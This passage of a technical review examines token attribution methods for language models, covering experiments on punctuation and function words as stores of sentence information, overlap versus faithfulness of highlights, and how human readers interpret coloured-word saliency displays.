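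The result for GPT-2 may have more to do with the end of the prompt than with punctuation. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark, which is the last token in their examples, was necessary and sufficient on its own in the last five layers. A decoder-only model normally predicts its answer from the last position, so in the top layer that position is necessary and sufficient whatever token is there. If DeepSeek and Gemma predict their answers from another token, such as a marker after the question, part of the difference between the models would not come from how they treat punctuation.

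Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's layers 0 to 4. In layer 4, accuracy was low when Chauhan and colleagues set only the full stops' vectors to zero, but high when they zeroed every vector except the question mark's. The full stops were zero in both cases and the question mark's vector was the same, so the full stops can't have held information the model lacked elsewhere. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the many other non-zero vectors "dilute" the question mark, and accuracy did fall gradually as they restored more of them. Whatever the exact reason, a drop in accuracy after zeroing vectors doesn't prove that those vectors contained the answer.

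Exchanging vectors is a better test because the inserted vector is one the model produced. Chauhan and colleagues ran the model on a text that began "Ben is purple", took the vector at the first full stop, and used it to replace the vector at the same place in a text that began "Dave is nice". They then asked the model, "Is Ben purple?" If it answered as though the second text had included "Ben is purple", the full stop's vector must have carried that fact.

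In DeepSeek, exchanging the full stop worked about 60% of the time in layer 4, against roughly 20% in other layers. In GPT-2, the success rate also peaked in layer 4. In both models, exchanging the sentence's words but not its full stop stopped working at about the same depth, as one would expect if the information had moved to the full stop by then. In Gemma, exchanging the full stop had almost no effect.

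Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma may differ because of its context length or because it learned from a larger model. Context length is a doubtful explanation, since their table lists a longer context for DeepSeek than for Gemma. The models also differ in size and in training. GPT-2 had all its weights adjusted for the task, while the other two had only small additions trained. Three models are too few to tell which difference matters, but the result shows that not every language model summarises sentences at full stops.

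### Examples in a prompt

People often instruct a language model by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of these examples the model uses to solve a new case. They divided the tokens into template (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stop words (including punctuation), and content. The stop-word group included only those that also occur in the instructions, so other function words counted as content.

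The model first read the whole prompt, which contained four examples. Bai and colleagues then blocked attention from the new case to one class of tokens in the examples. The instructions and the examples' labels always stayed visible. The table shows average accuracy on six classification tasks.

| Average accuracy (%) | Nothing hidden | Content hidden | Stop words hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
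| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Hiding the content tokens barely affected performance, although they far outnumbered the tokens in the other two classes. Hiding the stop words usually reduced performance slightly more, and hiding the template tokens reduced it by 23 to 34 percentage points.

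The last column may overstate the role of the template. In 20 of the 30 combinations of model and task, accuracy with only the template hidden was identical, to a tenth of a percentage point, to accuracy with both the template and the stop words hidden. That is very unlikely if the conditions differed, because stop words on their own helped these models a lot. Llama 2 7B averaged 37.9% with only content and labels visible in the examples, compared with 59.4% with only stop words and labels visible. The software may have hidden both the template and the stop words in many of the runs, in which case the large falls would show the importance of the two together.

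Bai and colleagues also deleted the content words from the prompt instead of hiding their positions. In both versions, the new case has access to the same template, stop-word and label tokens in the examples. The vectors at those tokens could absorb information from the content words only in the version where those words were hidden.

| Average accuracy (%) | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
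|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hidden | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Content deleted | 44.3 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 |

This nearly separates a token from the information at its position. The gap of 5.5 to 17.9 points suggests that the models had moved useful information from the content words to the filler tokens before reaching the new case. Some of the gap could instead arise because an example consisting of "Article:", a few commas and a label is strange input.

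The wording of the template also mattered, as well as the positions it provides for storing information. When Bai and colleagues replaced the template tokens with random strings, using the same strings in every example, average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% for Llama 33B and from 74.8% to 15.5% for Llama 7B. With new random strings in each example, it fell to 64.2% and 11.6%. A method that scores "Answer:" highly at the input layer could therefore be reflecting the model accurately.

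### Function words as anchors

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether function words act as anchors that help a model keep track of earlier text. They picked a content word for the model to predict and replaced all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it with newlines. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words. They repeated this for 20 or 21 distances of up to 105 tokens and counted how often replacing the function tokens lowered the target word's probability more than the control did.

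| Distances at which replacing function tokens did more damage | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Only prepositions in OPT clearly mattered more than content words. At a distance of 50 tokens, replacing them lowered the word's probability by 0.094, against 0.063 for the control. But the 16 results are far from independent, because each longer stretch of text contains all the shorter ones. Dangal and Shakya also warn that effect sizes varied by up to a factor of two when they repeated the experiment.

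For punctuation, the damage exceeded the control at 1 of 62 distances. This is evidence against the marks being important as tokens, but very weak evidence against their positions being important. A newline is also a common separator, and Zhang, Lin and Li count it as a function token. If a model only needs a break in the text where it can store a summary, a newline may work as well as a full stop.

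In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between neighbouring content words to roughly mark clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the target word in GPT-2 by 0.007, while a control that inserted random content words at random places lowered it by 0.029. The commas did less harm than the random words, which is not surprising, but Dangal and Shakya call this a benefit of commas. In Llama 3.2 3B, at a distance of 50 tokens, the target word rose 3,294 places in the model's ranking with commas and 280 with the control, but the changes in its probability were only around 0.00001.

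Finally, they made the models attend more to function tokens by adding a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^{\delta}$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With $\delta = 2$, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. Predictions in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not improve. In OPT, small gains at short distances and small losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. Predictions in Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though that result is based on only two runs.

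Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors rather than the attention they receive, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Training has already adjusted the attention weights to make predictions accurate, so a moderate increase or decrease should have no effect or do harm, however important the attention is. Later tokens also need to attend to a comma to use the information in its vector. Blocking that attention, as Bai and colleagues did, is a more informative test than increasing it.

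### What this means for a highlighted full stop

The results of Tigges and colleagues, the exchange of full stops in GPT-2 and DeepSeek, and the gap between hiding and deleting content words all indicate that some models move information to filler tokens and use it from there. So one can't dismiss a highlighted comma as an artefact just because commas carry little meaning.

But none of these experiments calculated attribution scores, so they can't show that any particular method is accurate. Even in a model that stores sentiment at commas, integrated gradients could highlight the wrong commas, or highlight the right ones for a reason unrelated to the stored sentiment. Similarly, attention weights can be large on a comma because it serves as an attention sink, not because it stores sentiment.

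A direct check would compare the full stops that a method highlights with other full stops in the same texts. For each one, researchers would swap its vector in a middle layer for one from another text and, in a separate test, replace the full stop in the input with another mark, such as a semicolon. If only the first change affects the output, the model is using the vector at that position, regardless of which mark is there. A high score would then be faithful at the middle layer but suspect at the input layer. If neither change affects the output more for the highlighted full stops than for the others, the method's choice among them provides no information about the model.

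One result for BERT counts against stored summaries as the main reason punctuation is highlighted. If they were the main reason, punctuation's share of the highlighted words should rise in the layers where the summaries build up. In Ramnath and colleagues' counts for SQuAD, that share was already about 11% at layer 0, before anything could be stored, and never rose much above that. BERT might still need punctuation marks as signals to collect information, which would raise their scores at layer 0, but random selection would also give a share of about 11%.

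## Human highlights and human readers

Deleting a full stop or swapping its vector tests whether an attribution reflects the model. Other studies test attributions by comparing the highlights with words that annotators marked as important. Separate experiments examine what readers think a highlight means.

### Overlap with annotators' marks

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used three datasets in which annotators had marked the words that justify the correct label. On average, annotators marked 5 of 27 tokens in e-SNLI, 56 of 835 in long film reviews, and 10 of 20.5 in tweets labelled by sentiment.

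The study ranked the methods by average precision. If $H$ is the set of marked tokens and $r_i$ is the rank that a method gives to token *i*,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \frac{\text{number of marked tokens in the top } r_i}{r_i}$$

A method that ranks two marked words first and third gets (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The table shows the results for BERT. The last column, where lower values are better, shows faithfulness, measured by masking tokens in order of importance and tracking how well the model still performs.

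| | Overlap, e-SNLI | Overlap, film reviews | Overlap, tweets | Masking, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 37.1 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 38.0 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 38.0 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 53.4 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 57.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 55.2 |
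| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 56.1 |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 48.1 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 56.1 |

The reduction from vectors to scores matters more here than the choice of gradient method. Guided backpropagation changes only the gradients of ReLU functions, which BERT doesn't use, so in BERT it should produce the same vectors as the plain gradient. On e-SNLI, the two methods got the same results with the L2 norm, but with the mean, the plain gradient scored 0.61 and guided backpropagation 0.34. This is probably because the software took absolute values for the plain gradient before averaging, as Captum does by default, but kept the signs for guided backpropagation.

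High overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a method has found what the model learned. Atanasova and colleagues also scored networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, the gradient's L2 norm scored 0.41 for an untrained LSTM and 0.50 for a trained one, compared with 0.30 for random scores. More than half of the trained LSTM's advantage over random scores was therefore present without training, perhaps because annotators tend to mark words in places where an LSTM's gradients are large anyway.

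A general preference for content words also raises the overlap, just as it raises agreement between methods. In Kamp and colleagues' comparison, about 79% of the annotators' marks fell on content words. Suppose an annotator marks four tokens in an average e-SNLI text of 24.4 tokens, about 12.7 of them content words. Four random tokens would share 0.66 tokens with the annotator on average, and four random content words would share

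$$4 \times \frac{0.79 \times 4}{12.7} \approx 1.0$$

That is a 50% improvement from a method that never looks at the model.

### Two opposed rankings

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained BERT models to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets and recommended SHAP and SOC, a form of occlusion. They judged the plain gradient, integrated gradients and attention to be unreliable.

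The two studies measured different things. Attanasio and colleagues discussed a few examples instead of averaging over a dataset, and they judged plausibility against their own expectations. They also wanted signed scores that show whether each word pushes towards or away from the misogynous label. Their plain gradient gave only positive scores, and they repeatedly cite this as the reason it was hard to interpret. Average precision doesn't penalise a method for lacking signs.

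Their examples look different if one ignores the signs of the scores. The paper prints scores for seven texts and the change in the model's output when each token is deleted. The plain gradient and SOC each gave their largest score to the token with the largest deletion effect in six of the seven texts, SHAP in five, and integrated gradients in two. In "You are a smart woman", which the model wrongly labelled misogynous, the gradient ranked "woman" first, and deleting that word lowered the predicted probability of misogyny by 48 percentage points. Seven texts are very few, but they give no reason to prefer SHAP to the gradient for finding important words. The poor result for integrated gradients doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Atanasova and colleagues didn't test that method.

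The sign of a score can also look more convincing than it should. The model labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" misogynous but not "David is in the kitchen". SHAP and SOC gave "David" a clearly negative score, as one would expect. But deleting "David" lowered the probability of misogyny by one percentage point, whereas deleting a word that pushes against the label should raise it. Replacing "Ann" with "David" did lower the probability, by 39 points, so whether the negative score is right depends on what "David" is compared with.

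### When overlap and faithfulness come apart

Atanasova and colleagues applied nine methods to BERT on e-SNLI, and the rankings of those methods by overlap with human highlights and by masking have a correlation of about 0.77. *DuTrust* (2021), which presents a sentiment dataset for testing explanations, also reports roughly the same order on both criteria for transformer models, with LIME first, integrated gradients second and attention last.

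This agreement is what one would expect when models rely on sensible words. It should disappear when a model uses a shortcut. Suppose annotators mark "dull" and "lifeless" in a film review, but the model relies on the phrase "3 out of 10". A faithful method ranks the phrase's four tokens first, so the marked words can rank no higher than fifth and sixth, and average precision is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac15 + \tfrac26\right) \approx 0.27$$

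A method that ranked the two adjectives first would get an overlap score of 1, even though it had missed what the model was doing. Overlap would therefore mislead developers when they most need the attribution.

Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge in ordinary data. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary fine-tuned models with prompt-based models, which complete a phrase such as "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible", using from eight training examples to the full dataset. With few examples, the prompt-based models' attributions overlapped significantly more with annotators' highlights. With more data, the fine-tuned models caught up, and the remaining differences were not significant. But fine-tuned models scored with Shapley value sampling had more faithful attributions than the prompt-based models at every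 training size.

In a smaller comparison on 100 e-SNLI texts, methods that overlapped more with human highlights were not always more faithful. For RoBERTa, attention had the highest overlap of three methods (0.53) but was the least faithful. For Vicuna, a larger model that generates text, attention had the lowest overlap (0.43, below the 0.48 expected by chance) but was more faithful than integrated gradients.

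Zhou, Adel and colleagues also read 20 examples per dataset for each method. Integrated gradients tended to give function words negative scores, and attention often concentrated on a single token. The researchers suggest that this token holds information about the whole sentence. If so, attention would overlap less with human highlights because it marks a position that the model may use.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the texts where a method's highlights overlap more with human highlights are also the texts where they are more faithful to the model. They kept the top fifth of the tokens in each text, removed the rest, and counted how many of 50 random sets of the same size preserved less of the model's prediction. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models on e-SNLI, the correlation between this win rate and overlap with human highlights was below 0.04 in absolute value.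 With about 400 texts per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more. This result is consistent with the 0.77 above, because a method can do well on both measures on average even if its most plausible highlights aren't its most faithful ones.

Implausible highlights did badly in some of Basu and Chakraborty's other tests. When they deleted all the other tokens, the highlights did worse than random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method. Most of these cases involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the gradient picked "a" and "movie". A random set will often include a word like "gorgeous", so a method that picks "a" is likely to do worse. Attention sinks usually form at the first position in these models, which could explain the high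 gradients, but they didn't test this.

Plausibility can rise as faithfulness falls. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) had models cite the words behind their own answers. This isn't an attribution method, but the cited words can be scored for both plausibility and faithfulness. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its answers in English instead of the input language, overlap with human marks rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for Bengali and comprehensiveness fell from 0.72 to 0.46 for Hindi, while accuracy hardly changed.

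### How readers judge a coloured word

Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in red. For one word per sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The researchers had actually drawn the colours at random for each participant, without using a model. A word's colour was therefore not systematically related to its length or meaning, so any effect of length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the readers.

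They fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings. It assumes that a rating reflects a continuous score

$$r^* = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + u_{\text{reader}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

where the data determine the shape of each function. If readers went by colour alone, $f_2$ would be flat. Colour did have by far the largest effect, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour, which suggests that participants partly rated what they themselves found important.

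One participant was unsure why a full stop after "Room was amazing" would matter and gave it a 3, even though the AI had coloured it red. A full stop is short and neutral, and both traits tend to lower ratings.

Word position had no detectable effect in English, but it did in a second study, in which 25 German speakers rated words for a supposed fact-checking model. Grammar and capital letters also mattered there. In this kind of statistical model, a difference of $b$ in $r^*$ multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by $e^b$:

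| Effect in the German study | Difference $b$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word, compared with lower case | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Number before a noun, compared with punctuation | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Expression of time, compared with punctuation | 1.70 | 5.5 |

German capitalises every noun, so nouns gain from the first effect. The other two effects are among the largest estimated across dozens of grammatical categories, and picking out the largest estimates tends to exaggerate them. Even so, these effects can lead readers to see a preference for numbers over punctuation in evenly spread colours.

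In a third study, 60 participants saw real attribution scores, computed with integrated gradients for a sentiment model, and word length again affected their ratings. The study also tested two corrections. One used the fitted statistical model to strengthen the colour of words that readers would probably underrate and weaken the colour of those they would overrate. The other replaced colours with bars of equal width above the words.

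The bars eliminated the effect of word length. The colour correction eliminated a drift in ratings during the experiment, but it replaced the word-length effect with a different, equally distorting one. Neither display removed most of the other effects. Bars may also be unpopular with readers, who consistently found them less useful than the other displays of attention weights tested on medical documents in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025).

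### Neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word changes how readers judge the next. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values. Word length again affected the ratings in both groups.

With random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left raised the rating of a moderately coloured word if the two formed a phrase such as "ice hockey". If they didn't form a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side lowered the rating. Jacovi and colleagues call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast. The effect of a left neighbour in the same phrase varied by about one point on the $r^*$ scale. Raising the word's own colour from 25% to 75% of full strength added about 5 to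 6.5 points, so the neighbour's effect was at most a fifth as large.

The existence of some effect is more certain than its details. The p-values for the four combinations of side and phrase were 0.002, 0.038, 0.049 and 0.58, and only the smallest, for left neighbours outside a phrase, would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. With SHAP values, the only significant effect came from right neighbours within a phrase (p = 0.01). The researchers suggest that this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other.

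Assimilation could matter for determiners. If a method highlights "ships" but not "the", readers may think the whole phrase is important. This would hide some of the disagreement between methods that highlight different words in the phrase. But the experiments didn't compare word classes in this way.

### Highlights that look sensible

These distortions can't explain the word-class counts in Kamp and colleagues' study, because software computed the counts from the scores. But they can affect anyone who judges what a model relies on by looking at a few coloured texts. For example, if "the" and "ships" have equally high scores, the reader may remember only "ships".

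They may also influence which method a developer chooses. A developer who chooses the method whose highlights look right will tend to get one that favours content words, and may then miss a shortcut such as the articles in the relabelled beer reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when an explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

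Readers don't always trust highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most participants judged word highlighting negatively as an explanation of why an AI system had called a review fake. One asked for a short note on why each highlighted passage was relevant. Some used the highlights mainly to judge the review rather than to understand the system. Such readers would see a highlighted comma as a poor reason to call a review fake, even if the system did rely on it.

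Schuff et al. and Jacovi et al. asked readers about one word at a time, so their results don't show how large a false pattern readers would see across many texts. Researchers could measure this by colouring words at random in a hundred texts and asking readers which kinds of word the model had relied on. If readers named nouns more often than full stops, after allowing for how common each is, that preference would have come from the readers.
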